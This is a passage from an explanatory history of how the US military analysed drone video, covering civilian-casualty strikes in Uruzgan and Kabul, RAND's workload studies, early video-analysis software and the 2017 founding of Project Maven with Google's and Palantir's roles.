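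Overload may still have made things worse, since busy people have less time to question what they already believe. The night duty officer at Kandahar usually followed eight to ten operations at once, but this operation was the main one that night. His larger problem was inexperience, as he had been in the post for three weeks. He woke none of his superiors.

The analysts made mistakes too. Their leader changed "children" to "adolescents" after deciding that they looked between 7 and 13 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times. McHale still found that nothing the analysts did or failed to do had "negatively influenced the engagement". That seems generous, because the captain judged the target legitimate partly based on who was in the vehicles, and the analysts' count of 21 men and no women supported his decision.

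### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, three men and seven children. The children were between 2 and 16 years old, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Three days earlier, a suicide bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghans. American officials had intelligence that another attack was coming and would involve a white Toyota Corolla (Khan, 2023, *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*). Analysts then saw a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound.

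A strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions about what it saw during the eight hours the car was followed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. When someone loaded a package into the car, analysts wrongly concluded that the package contained explosives, according to Truthout's account of military documents that the New York Times obtained.

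Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case and interviewed 29 people. His *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the deaths to execution errors "combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to take new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said found no violation of the law. His recommendations included procedures to reduce confirmation bias and a review of how strike teams check for civilians.

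Said also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. He told reporters that the strike team could easily have missed the child in real time, according to The Washington Times (2021). Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that he had "the luxury of time to review that data over weeks", while the team had hours. Said also knew that children had died there, so he knew what to look for.

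### Missing and misreading

Nobody noticed the child in the courtyard, who was visible in the video, while people saw the package in the car but misinterpreted it. More attention should help more with the first kind of mistake, because it gives viewers more evidence but doesn't change how they interpret it.

During the Uruzgan watch, the mission operations commander in Florida doubled every position on the analysts' crew. The extra people could help find a child in the video, but they could not make the pilot believe the report. In Kabul, eight hours of observation gave the analysts more ordinary acts to interpret, but none of those acts changed their initial belief. A longer watch may even do harm in such a case, because each ambiguous act looks like further confirmation.

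Some people read the Uruzgan video correctly, or nearly correctly. The lead analyst used her map to check whether the vehicles could still be heading for the troops, and Cowan asked whether anything on the screen met the legal test for a strike. Each was checking a specific claim that the video could have contradicted. Being new to the situation was not enough by itself, because the officer who took over the Kandahar operations floor that morning heard his predecessor's account of the night first and accepted that the travellers were probably hostile.

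The two errors can overlap, because expectation also causes people to miss things. Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the Special Forces task force from Bagram, pressed Kandahar to strike because he thought the vehicles were closing in on the troops. An icon in the corner of the video showed that they were heading south-west. When an investigator pointed this out, Benton replied, "Okay, well I missed that." Sometimes closer attention would not help, because the camera cannot see the people who are there. A witness to the Kabul strike said that civilians had been "masked in the courtyard", according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

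Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the Kabul strike took place without help from Project Maven. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten civilians would have lived if the project's software had not been delayed in reaching drone video. Software that marks people might have drawn someone's attention to the child in the last two minutes, which could have stopped the launch. But it could not have shown what was in the package. Even if it had correctly marked a man, a car and a package for eight hours, those marks would have fitted the analysts' theory as well as they fitted the truth.

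## What was tried before machine learning

Before the Pentagon turned to machine learning, the Air Force assigned more analysts to watch video, studied how television companies handle it, and began using searchable archives. Government laboratories and contractors also built several kinds of software to find things in footage.

### Still-image analysts in front of video

In January 2010 the trade magazine C4ISR Journal wrote about the challenge of doubling the number of analysts in uniform. Most of these analysts had trained mainly on still pictures. Experts from nearly 20 intelligence organisations had assessed more than 50 separate tasks and told NIMA in 1999 that video analysis has needs of its own. Hollock describes how the work differs at a ground station, where still-image and video analysts have the same job code. A still-image analyst gets one picture at a time, researches the place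 and consults colleagues before writing a report. A video analyst may have to tell a unit under fire what is happening as it happens.

The Air Force prepared analysts for video with a short certification. Only the last four to six weeks of their training dealt mainly with video, and they spent almost all of that time on real missions under an instructor's supervision. Analysts then had to requalify in still imagery every 18 months while working on video, and their still-image skills typically faded.

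In the summer of 2014, Colonel Timothy Haugh, the new commander of the wing that runs the ground stations, told airmen he wanted them to be world-class analysts. An imagery analyst from Langley replied that this was impossible: "I have too many things I'm supposed to be an expert on." The training plan listed 21 tasks for tactical work, which includes drone video, and 103 for strategic work on still images. Promotion tests drew on both. One sergeant had only supported drone missions, so while deployed he spent his free time after full shifts with satellite-image analysts to prepare for his test.

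The Air Force defended the arrangement as flexible because supervisors could move the same person between still images and video. RAND found in 2012 that most sites regularly moved analysts this way when technical problems elsewhere brought them extra video. In 2017, however, Hollock wrote that analysts very rarely switched between the two during a day. She wanted the Air Force to consider creating a separate video speciality, as it had already done for targeting. That would have let about half of the network's imagery analysts, who worked mainly on video, skip the 103 strategic tasks.

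The extra analysts helped the Air Force keep someone watching every live feed, but few people were left to study recordings. *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021) found that routine tasks still often kept analysts from larger strategic work.

### Lessons from reality television

As demand for video grew after 2001, the Air Force reorganised its ground stations into one global system, according to the Mitchell Institute (2021). Each aircraft still had its own crew of analysts. In a 2012 study commissioned by the Air Force, RAND looked to two civilian industries for a better arrangement.

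Security companies save labour by having each guard watch several screens. RAND advised against this because of British experiments from the early 1970s, in which volunteers watched staged prison footage and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious. With one screen, they caught every incident. With four or nine, they caught 83 to 84 per cent, and with sixteen, no more than 64 per cent.

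Reality television was a closer match for drone surveillance, since small crews film people around the clock for weeks. According to Nextgov's *From 'Jersey Shore' to the Drone Wars*, RAND consulted producers of shows such as *Rock of Love: Charm School*. A typical production uses 12 to 16 cameras, about as many feeds as one ground station might handle. A director watches all the camera feeds on one wall and sends mobile crews to film whatever looks promising.

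Junior producers type notes on what they see as they watch, a practice called live logging. Each usually watches four feeds and follows particular cast members from camera to camera. Software attaches the notes to the matching moments of video, and producers later add the time, the place and the names of the people in view. Editors search the notes instead of rewatching most of the footage, but assembling one episode from a few days of filming still takes them one to two weeks.

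RAND recommended that analysts sit in similar control rooms, facing a shared display of video and other intelligence. It also recommended assigning teams to a region instead of an aircraft. A small "area crew" would handle live work and draw extra people from a pool that otherwise studied less urgent material. In RAND's hypothetical day in Baghdad, the crew starts with five people, grows to 14 after a mortar attack and shrinks back to five. If one drone replaces another over a patrol base, the same analysts keep watching the base.

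RAND found that scrolling chat text competes with video for an analyst's attention. Its immediate proposal was a headset that turns speech into text in the existing chat rooms, which it wanted to keep because chat shows clearly who is talking to whom. It also recommended a standard vocabulary and a single contact for each ground unit. News reports overstated the proposed change to chat. Nextgov wrote that analysts would use headphones instead of chat windows, and Defense One's *What can UAV analysts learn from 'Jersey Shore'?* also reported that they would rely less on chat.

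The most far-reaching proposal was "PED triage". The area crew's supervisor would choose which feeds needed live watching, and analysts would review the rest later, mostly in fast-forward. This would save time, but analysts would miss more. The prison experiments had shown that viewers are more likely to miss brief incidents, and at four times normal speed, a man bending down for 20 seconds appears to do so for only five.

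RAND expected only modest effects at first. The extra people in the Baghdad example must already be on shift, so the plan uses analysts better without reducing the number a site needs. Unlike analysts, television crews know everyone on camera, often know roughly what is about to happen, and can miss things without serious consequences.

### Tags and replays from sports broadcasting

Popular Science's *Overwhelmed with Data Feeds, Military Turns to NFL Broadcast Tricks* (2010) reported that the Air Force was installing a $500 million computer system and learning from ESPN and Fox Sports how to pick out and send video highlights. Officials who visited ESPN saw that its staff could call up every clip of a given football player.

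Harris Corporation, which supplied video systems to broadcasters and sports arenas, adapted its technology for intelligence work as the Full-Motion Video Asset Management Engine, or FAME. The system tags video with details such as the time, place and type of event, and stores the analysts' chat with it. An analyst who searches for "IED", the military's abbreviation for a homemade bomb, gets every clip with that tag, along with related reports and photographs. This improved the dissemination step of PED and made it easier to return to old footage.

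Use of such systems was patchy. FAME became part of Valiant Angel, a military video system that Lockheed Martin developed. US Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, chose not to deploy Valiant Angel as planned. When RAND visited Langley, the analysts there were trying a General Dynamics archive but had made little use of its search functions. One airman told RAND that the software was there only to make it easier to build PowerPoint slides.

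Analysts in Kansas had success borrowing a simpler tool, an ordinary TiVo home recorder. They used it to show each feed on a wall with a delay of 20 to 30 seconds, so when one analyst called out a possible incident, a colleague could look up and see it on the delayed feed. Air National Guard ground stations later adopted the practice, according to RAND.

Tagging could not reduce the amount of footage that people had to watch. A drone can record its time and position automatically, but someone had to see a man digging before they could tag him. Suppose the cameras record 100 people digging beside roads, and analysts notice 70 of them but log only 50 in words that a later search will match. The search finds those 50, and the person searching can't tell from the results that it missed the other 50. Any mistake the first viewer made also stays in the tags.

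Broadcasters have less of this problem. As many as 40 cameras may cover one game, a large crew watches it, and everybody knows what a goal looks like. An Air Force drone usually has one camera pointed at a place where nobody knows which event will matter. Gifford, a speaker quoted by C4ISRNET, still wanted video analysts to have something like NFL RedZone, a television channel that switches between American football games to show the best moments. He complained that people in the ground stations were in effect watching every game in full. But RedZone can skip the dull parts only because its own staff watch all the games. Analysts could get the same service without a second set of viewers only if software did the watching.

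### Software that finds movement

The National Photographic Interpretation Center, which studied American satellite photographs during the Cold War, explored early computer methods for analysing them, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026). In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, Ratches (2011) still judged the performance of software for recognising military targets "largely deficient". The main difficulty was finding targets in realistic surroundings. Limits on sharing classified data also made it harder for academic ideas to reach the military.

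In a second RAND study, *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) examined which parts of the analysts' work software could do. They considered software that could find and follow people and vehicles, recognise activities and work out how all three were related. They assessed how ready such systems were and recommended using them to direct analysts to significant frames. They also advised the military to concentrate on specific targets and environments, which suggests they did not expect one system to work everywhere. Their call for standard tests, using footage with known correct answers, suggests buyers had no reliable way to compare products.

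Background subtraction was one method that Cordova and colleagues thought useful in the near term. For each pixel, the software estimates the usual brightness *b* and random variation *σ*. It marks the pixel as changed when the current brightness *x* satisfies |*x* − *b*| > *kσ*, where *k* sets how large a change must be to count. The method needs no training examples, and an engineer can explain every mark it makes.

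If *k* is 3 and the variation follows a bell curve, about 0.27 per cent of unchanged pixels will cross the limit by chance. In a frame of 1.8 billion pixels, that is almost five million false marks. The software therefore has to look for clusters of changed pixels or for changes that persist over several frames.

This method works well with fixed security cameras, and Nextgov's *Taking video analytics to the next level* (2014) lists motion detection for guarding perimeters among its main government uses. But a drone's camera moves, so every pixel changes. Software must first line up the frames and correct for parallax, the shift that makes a tall building seem to lean as the aircraft passes.

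Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *From Video to Knowledge* describes Persistics, the laboratory's system for processing wide-area imagery on graphics processors. According to the ACLU's summary of that article, Persistics combined the pictures from several cameras, stabilised them and separated moving objects from the background. It could then follow a vehicle, list every vehicle seen at an address or show when traffic departed from its usual pattern. Livermore's partner in the work was the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, NIMA's successor. The agency's John Rush told Earth Imaging Journal that in this kind of imagery the motion matters, "not the imagery".

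The same separation let the system heavily compress whatever did not change. According to AFCEA, Persistics reduced raw wide-area video a thousandfold, compared with thirtyfold for standard methods. Livermore expected the ARGUS camera, planned for the second Gorgon Stare, to produce several terabytes a minute. At three terabytes a minute, the compressed stream would still be about 400 megabits per second, 40 times what CorpWatch says a Reaper's radio link can carry. AFCEA also describes Persistics as ground-based, which would mean it could compress the data only after the data had left the aircraft.

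Persistics automated much of the processing and some of the tracking that analysts did by hand. It could show that a car had stopped beside a road for ten minutes, but not whether the driver had changed a tyre or buried a bomb. Livermore's researchers were still working on ways to recognise suspicious patterns of behaviour.

### From nouns to verbs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, tried to get computers to recognise behaviour in video. Dark Reading's *DARPA sharpens focus on video analysis technology* (2011) describes two of its programmes, VIRAT and PerSEAS, which aimed to detect dangerous acts such as burying a bomb. A third, Mind's Eye, was meant to recognise many kinds of action. Its manager, James Donlon, told Airforce Technology that machine vision had mostly dealt with objects, the "nouns" of a scene, and that his programme would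 deal with actions, the "verbs".

DARPA launched Mind's Eye in September 2010 and chose 12 teams to do the research and three to build the results into equipment. The first year's budget was about $5 million, or roughly $333,000 per team, according to Communications of the ACM. Maryann Lawlor reported in SIGNAL Magazine that the teams had to recognise actions described by 48 verbs, using cameras on ground vehicles or poles. Even complete success would therefore have left unsolved the problem of recognising the same actions from the air, where a person may be only a few pixels tall.

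Donlon said in *DARPA seeks breakthroughs in computer vision* that existing methods of sorting video into categories "break down horribly when you get to anything transactional". For example, one frame of two people standing together looks much the same whether one is giving the other a parcel, taking it or just shaking hands. The programme released 7,676 realistic videos to researchers because, he argued, their field rewarded small gains on tidy collections over weaker results on messy ones.

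A team at Colorado State University used software that grouped similar objects and movements without being told their names. Its findings took forms such as "object view #17 did action #8", so people still had to match the groups to words. The university's *Mind's Eye* shows clips from the second year's test in which the system detected people approaching each other and someone digging. The clips were selected, so they show that the system could work but not how often it failed.

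### Why hand-designed methods failed, and what changed in 2012

Most earlier recognition software depended on features that engineers chose by hand. To find a truck, for example, an engineer might have the program measure the directions of edges in a patch of the image and compare them with those of known trucks. This works when trucks look roughly the same, but a truck seen from eight directions, at five levels of zoom, in colour or infrared, and under four kinds of light has 320 different appearances. A tree or tarpaulin covering part of the truck adds more. Loosening the rules to catch these cases makes the program label sheds and walls as trucks too.

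Deep learning replaced the hand-picked features with ones that a program learns from labelled examples. Its breakthrough came in 2012 at the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that they had trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs with two consumer graphics cards. The right answer was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. By 2015 the winning entry's error rate was below 4 per cent.

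Engineers could now deal with a new kind of footage by adding examples of it instead of writing new rules. However, objects were far easier to recognise in the contest's photographs than in drone video, because most of the photographs were taken from ground level and showed the object large and clear. Actions also remained harder to recognise than objects. A later programme at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, aimed only to detect 75 per cent of specified activities with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, according to AFCEA's *IARPA's Artificial Intelligence Analyzes Behaviors*. If that 2 per cent is a share of running time, one camera running all day would produce almost half an hour of false alarms.

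Deep learning also typically required thousands of examples of each object class that people had already labelled. Photographs from the internet did not show trucks as they appear in a Predator's infrared video, so people would have to go through drone footage frame by frame and mark the trucks before software could take over any of the watching.

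## How Project Maven was set up in 2017

The Pentagon's effort to use deep learning on drone footage began with Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps colonel and intelligence officer who had long been unhappy with the military's software. In Afghanistan in 2001, he listed al-Qaeda targets in Excel and drew the links between people in PowerPoint, according to Kraus, who reviewed the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 history of the project. Manson told Justin Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor and a young Marine had hauled a computer to Kandahar by helicopter and found it useful mainly as a heater. Ten years later, Cukor helped introduce a data platform from the software company Palantir. The platform combined records from different sources and showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

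### The white dot

By 2016 Cukor was working at the Pentagon, where he attended the Breakfast Club, a group of senior defence and intelligence officials who met to discuss how the United States could keep its technological lead. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, sometimes dropped in. The officials wanted a pilot project for AI, and Cukor proposed applying computer vision to drone video.

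Work liked the idea and asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared. Work was impressed, according to Kraus, and soon formally approved the project.

The demonstration showed that a detector could learn to recognise an object from the air, but it could not show how many objects the detector would miss in ordinary footage, or how often it would put a dot where there was no object.

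### What Work ordered

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), on 26 April. The team's broad objective was to turn the Pentagon's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". Its first task was to field technology that would "augment or automate" the processing, exploitation and dissemination of video from tactical and medium-altitude drones, to support the campaign against the Islamic State. Work expected this to reduce the burden on analysts, produce more useful intelligence and improve military decisions.

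He gave the team three jobs:

- Organise the labelling of data, and develop, buy or modify algorithms.
- Work out what computing power the algorithms needed and how to provide it.
- Build the algorithms into established military systems in 90-day "sprints", a term borrowed from software companies.

The first algorithms were to detect objects in video, classify them and raise alerts. If the sprints went well, the team would move on to other areas of defence intelligence. Work also told the team to consolidate all existing AI initiatives in that field, so its remit was much wider than drone video from the start.

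The under secretary of defense for intelligence oversaw the team, together with a steering group that included the armed services and the Pentagon's lawyers. The team also reported to Work every month. He wanted the first report by 1 May, which Breaking Defense pointed out was only five days away, including a weekend. Work had reason to hurry because he was an Obama appointee who had agreed to stay on under President Trump during the transition, and Trump had already named his replacement.

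Work's memo set many deadlines but no standard of accuracy. He did not specify what share of the people or vehicles in a video the software had to find, or how many false alarms analysts should tolerate. He also did not mention targeting.

### Six people and about $70 million

The team started with six members, none of them an expert in AI or even computer science, according to Allen. Shanahan was its director, and Cukor ran it day to day as its chief. Cukor told his staff not to break the law but was more relaxed about breaking policy, Manson told Hendrix.

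Part of the project already existed. In November 2017, Shanahan told the online military journal OTH that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, under Will Roper, had been working on AI for overhead imagery, and that the two efforts had combined under the name Project Maven. The Pentagon redirected the older project's funding to drone video, according to Manson's interview in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). That probably helped the team start quickly.

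Allen put Project Maven's cost at about $70 million. The Department of Defense budgeted $221.2 million for the 2020 fiscal year alone, but by then the project also covered high-altitude aircraft and captured enemy material.

The team relied on outside companies for most of the technical work. By November it had hired a company to help with labelling and four startups to write algorithms. Each startup received the same data, and the team would use whichever algorithms worked best on video and keep the others for different problems. Shanahan called this the "Darwinism approach". Another Pentagon office, Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, helped recruit companies that normally avoided military contracts. More than 300 people from industry and universities attended an event for potential partners on 24 October, according to Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence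 for DoD Challenges*.

Work wanted the software in real use by the end of 2017. Allen describes the schedule as six months from when funding arrived, whereas ordinary military purchases take years or decades. The team met the deadline in early December, when its first algorithms went to special operations forces in Somalia. Software for the Predator and Reaper was to follow in the spring. The team would then work on Gorgon Stare's wide-area imagery, which Shanahan considered a "PhD-level challenge".

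Meeting the deadline did not show that the software worked well. Shanahan told OTH that the team was planning on the first algorithms "not being exactly right". He wanted to deliver them quickly, see what analysts did with them, and cover more object classes and aircraft in later sprints.

### Why drone video came first

According to Allen, experts from industry and universities had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem that had a lot of data, where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. Drone video met the first two conditions. American drones were already flying over active combat zones, so there was new footage to work with and a place to try the results. Cukor also thought computer vision was ready. In a speech in July 2017 he called the commercial technology "stunning", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer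 Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

Drone video met the last two conditions only for some kinds of work. An analyst can correct the total if software miscounts the cars in a market over a month, but nobody can undo the mistake if it overlooks a child beside a car shortly before a missile launch. The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes had both depended on live drone video of the kind the new software was supposed to analyse. Allen described the stakes as low when AI was "merely counting" cars but noted that the same video could help determine whether a person was a lawful target.

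The Pentagon publicly justified the project mainly by citing a shortage of analysts. Shanahan told an intelligence conference that adding 1,000 more was "neither realistic nor feasible" with the available money, according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). Based on the 2011 figures, however, 160 to 480 more analysts could have studied all the recordings from the Air Force's ordinary drone cameras. His argument was stronger for Gorgon Stare, which recorded far more than people could examine, but the team had postponed work on that harder problem.

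Manson told The Verge that the military sometimes analysed as little as 4 per cent of what it collected. Air Force analysts watched nearly all their narrow-view video live, so the figure probably refers to closer study of recordings, or to a collection that included data from other sensors.

The other motive was competition with China. Work had been the main author of the Third Offset Strategy, the Obama administration's plan to regain a technological lead over China and Russia. Manson told The Wire China that Work believed nuclear weapons had given the United States its first such lead and precision-guided weapons its second, and that AI and autonomy would provide the third. Work's memo opens with the need to keep an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors" and discusses drone video only later.

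Shanahan was blunter, telling OTH that China was investing billions of dollars in AI and that the United States would fall behind if it did not do the same. Cukor also argued in a 2017 draft paper that the government should help venture capitalists make money from AI, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book. He hoped defence spending would keep young AI companies from looking for customers in China.

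How far ahead China was, or whether it was competing at all, is less certain. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that American military documents discussed this use of AI before Chinese ones did, and that officials may have exaggerated the threat somewhat to win support. Fear of China still influenced the project. Officials preparing for a war with China saw software that helped analysts watch Somalia as a trial run, valuable partly because it could get the rest of the military to adopt AI. Allen quotes Shanahan describing Maven as a "spark" for the whole department.

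### What the founders promised

The software would start with 38 object classes, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State. In his July speech, Cukor said he hoped that an analyst would eventually do "twice as much work, potentially three times as much". He called the increase a goal, gave no date for it and did not define "work". C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* took him to mean the amount of data an analyst could process in a given time, which is the natural reading. By that measure, an analyst who got through twice as many hours of video would be doing twice as much work, even if they missed more of what the video showed.

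Shanahan told OTH that he wanted analysts to spend less time "staring at full motion video screens" and more time on "the hard, analytical work" and on considering contrarian views. He did not expect to need fewer people. Although Work's memo had used the word "automate", Shanahan avoided it because he feared that decision-makers would take analysts away too soon.

Both promises depend on the same gain in speed. If an analyst works *k* times as fast and the amount of footage stays the same, the share of time saved is 1 − 1/*k*, or half the working day at twice the speed and two-thirds at three times. If analysts work twice as fast but commanders have them analyse twice as much footage, they save no time. At the 53 per cent annual growth rate of 2001 to 2011, the amount of footage would have doubled in about 20 months, cancelling out a doubling in speed. Predator and Reaper flying hours had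 levelled off by 2017, so analysts of ordinary drone video had a much better chance of keeping the time saved than analysts of wide-area imagery.

An analyst cannot watch a live feed at double speed. To do twice as much, the analyst must follow two feeds at once or look away from one and rely on an alert. The British prison experiments had shown that people miss more when they watch several screens. Looking away saves time only if the analyst trusts the software when it reports nothing. Shanahan expected the first few months to be "the worst of both worlds", with the software tracking objects perfectly well while an analyst stared at the same screen.

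Cukor also gave an assurance about weapons, saying that AI would not be "selecting a target" "any time soon" and would complement the human operator. He ruled out only target selection, and only for an unspecified period. This left room for software that finds a possible target, works out its position and shows it to a person who makes the choice. In its report on the newly signed memo, Breaking Defense had warned that whoever prepares the information and options does much of the deciding, even if someone else is formally in charge.

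### Whether targeting was the aim from the start

According to Manson, Cukor and his backers wanted "from the outset" to use AI to target people and objects. She interviewed hundreds of people for her book and spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year. Work told her he had always seen AI as a step towards two kinds of autonomy. "Autonomy at rest" was a digital system that would find targets and act as mission control, and "autonomy on the move" meant drones and other uncrewed weapons. When Manson asked another participant whether strikes had been part of the plan, he replied, "yeah, of course, it's not like we're doing it for kicks".

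Cukor's plans for the white dot went further than the demonstration suggested, and beyond what a tool for reviewing video would need. He imagined dots on a digital map, each giving an object's coordinates, its elevation and whatever else the military knew about it. A user would be able to click on a dot and use the coordinates to aim a weapon.

Most of this evidence consists of memories, and people tend to remember their plans as clearer than they were, particularly after a project succeeds. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called Cukor the "founding father of AI targeting", which gives the founders a reason to say they foresaw it. Kraus admires Manson's book but wonders whether its sources sometimes gave her a curated view. Manson told The Wire China that for several years the word "targeting" did not come up even in internal discussions. She explains that AI targeting was untested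 and controversial, and that targeting belonged to the operations side of the military, while Maven was an intelligence project. Her explanation is plausible, but the silence left few written traces of what the founders originally intended, so documents may never settle the question.

Shanahan's 2017 interview is stronger evidence because he gave it before the project became controversial. He told OTH that analysts could already see boxes around objects, with confidence levels. He said they now needed geo-registration, which ties each mark to a position on the ground and "will allow for targeting and other operational activities". He also named targeting among the problems the team would take up after video. Even in the July speech that contained his reassurance about targets, Cukor said he hoped people and computers together would improve the ability of "weapon systems to detect objects".

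Manson told Hendrix that people said publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Shanahan's interview contradicts that claim but not Cukor's narrower assurance, since someone can plan a system that supplies coordinates and still expect a person to choose the target. In 2017 Breaking Defense described Work's vision similarly, with machines sorting data and people making the final decision. The team did not all share one plan, and Manson says Cukor's push for a common map of the battlefield was controversial among his own staff.

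Some of the founders' aims were humanitarian. Cukor wanted American forces to make fewer mistakes that killed civilians, allies and their own troops. He gave some of the companies a book about the rescue of Yazidi women abducted by the Islamic State, because he believed better intelligence might have made an American rescue possible. These aims are compatible with targeting, since identifying targets more accurately is one way to avoid hitting the wrong people.

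Manson's account is convincing about what the leaders hoped to build, but it doesn't show that they had a detailed plan for it in 2017. The memo accurately describes the project's first job but omits what the project's backers wanted it to lead to. For live drone video, the difference between that first job and the longer-term goal mattered less than either side suggested. Commanders were already using what analysts saw to decide on strikes, so software that changed what analysts saw would affect those decisions whatever its makers intended.

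### Google's part and Palantir's entry

Cukor wanted Google more than any other company. He first tried DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London, and then its research group Google Brain, without success. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, agreed to take part. Its engineers were to write computer vision algorithms to identify objects in drone video. Cukor also hoped the company would build the map for his white dots, a kind of Google Earth for war. Shanahan told OTH that a big internet company was working on the Reaper's wide-area imagery. He did not name the company, but it was probably Google.

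The public learned of Google's role in March 2018, when Gizmodo reported on an internal discussion at the company. By April, about 3,000 employees had signed a protest letter, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) puts the eventual total at more than 4,000. Nearly a dozen employees had resigned by May.

The protesters argued that Google should not be in "the business of war". Google replied that the software only flagged images for human review, that it was meant to save lives and that its uses were "non-offensive". One engineer who opposed the contract later told Manson that people always said such software would save lives but "don't really specify how". The objection was fair because, as C4ISRNET pointed out, the same detection software can be used to warn a patrol of an ambush or to help it plan one, and Google had no control over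 how the military used it.

The founder of Clarifai, another Maven contractor, accepted the Pentagon's case and wrote in *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018) that the goal of the company's work was to save the lives of soldiers and civilians. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Google's refusal to help the American military indirectly benefited China's, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). In the survey of machine-learning researchers behind *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 59 per cent supported Google's decision to leave the project and 9 per cent opposed it.

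Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its Project Maven contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, though it dropped these commitments less than seven years later.

The protest had more effect on which companies worked on Maven than on the work itself. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The startup Xnor.ai then maintained them for the military until early 2020, when Apple bought it and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services took on much of the remaining work on algorithms and computing.

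Google's departure also left Cukor without a company to build his map. He called Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and flew out to make his pitch. Palantir's executives doubted AI would be of much use, and they wanted to analyse the military's data, not build what they saw as a fancy interface for it. Cukor persuaded them, and over about six months Palantir developed a prototype in competition with other organisations, including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The prototype became the Maven Smart System.

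Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He had known the company since 2009 and often spent hours at its offices on Friday nights while it was developing the prototype. Cukor denied this, and Manson told Hendrix that, as far as she knew, no one had upheld the accusation. Cukor never went to work for Palantir. The early contracts brought the company little money, but they strengthened its position in the Pentagon, and it eventually got the data analysis work it had wanted.

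## How the software picks objects out of video

Before any company could write an algorithm for Project Maven, the team had to decide what the algorithm should look for. A detector marks only the kinds of object on a fixed list, called object classes, and Maven's list had 38. The first version to reach the field marked people, vehicles and several types of building, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

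### Object classes and labels

An object class has to be something a person can recognise in the picture. "Truck" works as a class, but "bomb-maker" does not, because a bomb-maker looks like anyone else. A detector with one class for people would have put boxes around the travellers in Uruzgan without distinguishing a fighter from a shopkeeper or a child. Separate classes for adults and children would have required more examples, and a sharper picture than the Predator's camera provided.

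The next problem was finding footage. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that several years of old video sat in cupboards and that the team could not get it to work with current systems. The team had to get permission to collect new video, for example from helicopters. Government Executive reported that the first algorithms learned from thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, so some of the archive must have been usable. The problem came up again when the team tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, because Navy patrol planes wiped their hard drives after every mission, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

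People then had to label the footage. A labeller opens a still frame, draws a box around each object on the list and picks its class. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so labellers usually work on a sample. They also have to be consistent. If one person calls a pickup a car and another calls it a truck, the network learns from contradictory examples. Manson said the team first used volunteers from the armed services, but their labels were not consistent enough. Some volunteers got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results.

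In October 2017, Google also sent wide-area images to CrowdFlower, a company that used crowd workers for labelling, according to emails obtained by The Intercept (2019). Google's engineers improved the labelling instructions over the following month. The emails also make it fairly clear that Google was the internet company Shanahan had not named.

By December 2017, people had labelled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January, according to Allen. If each image took a minute, labelling the remaining 850,000 would take about 14,000 hours, which is six weeks of full-time work for roughly 60 people.

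Divided evenly, 150,000 images would give each of the 38 classes just under 4,000, while *Point, click, destroy* says that training a single algorithm might take 10,000. Allen explains that a detector has to cope with different altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and densities of objects. For the truck with 320 appearances in the earlier example, 4,000 images would include only about 12 of each. Rare objects would have had far fewer examples than cars.

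### Training four algorithms on the same data

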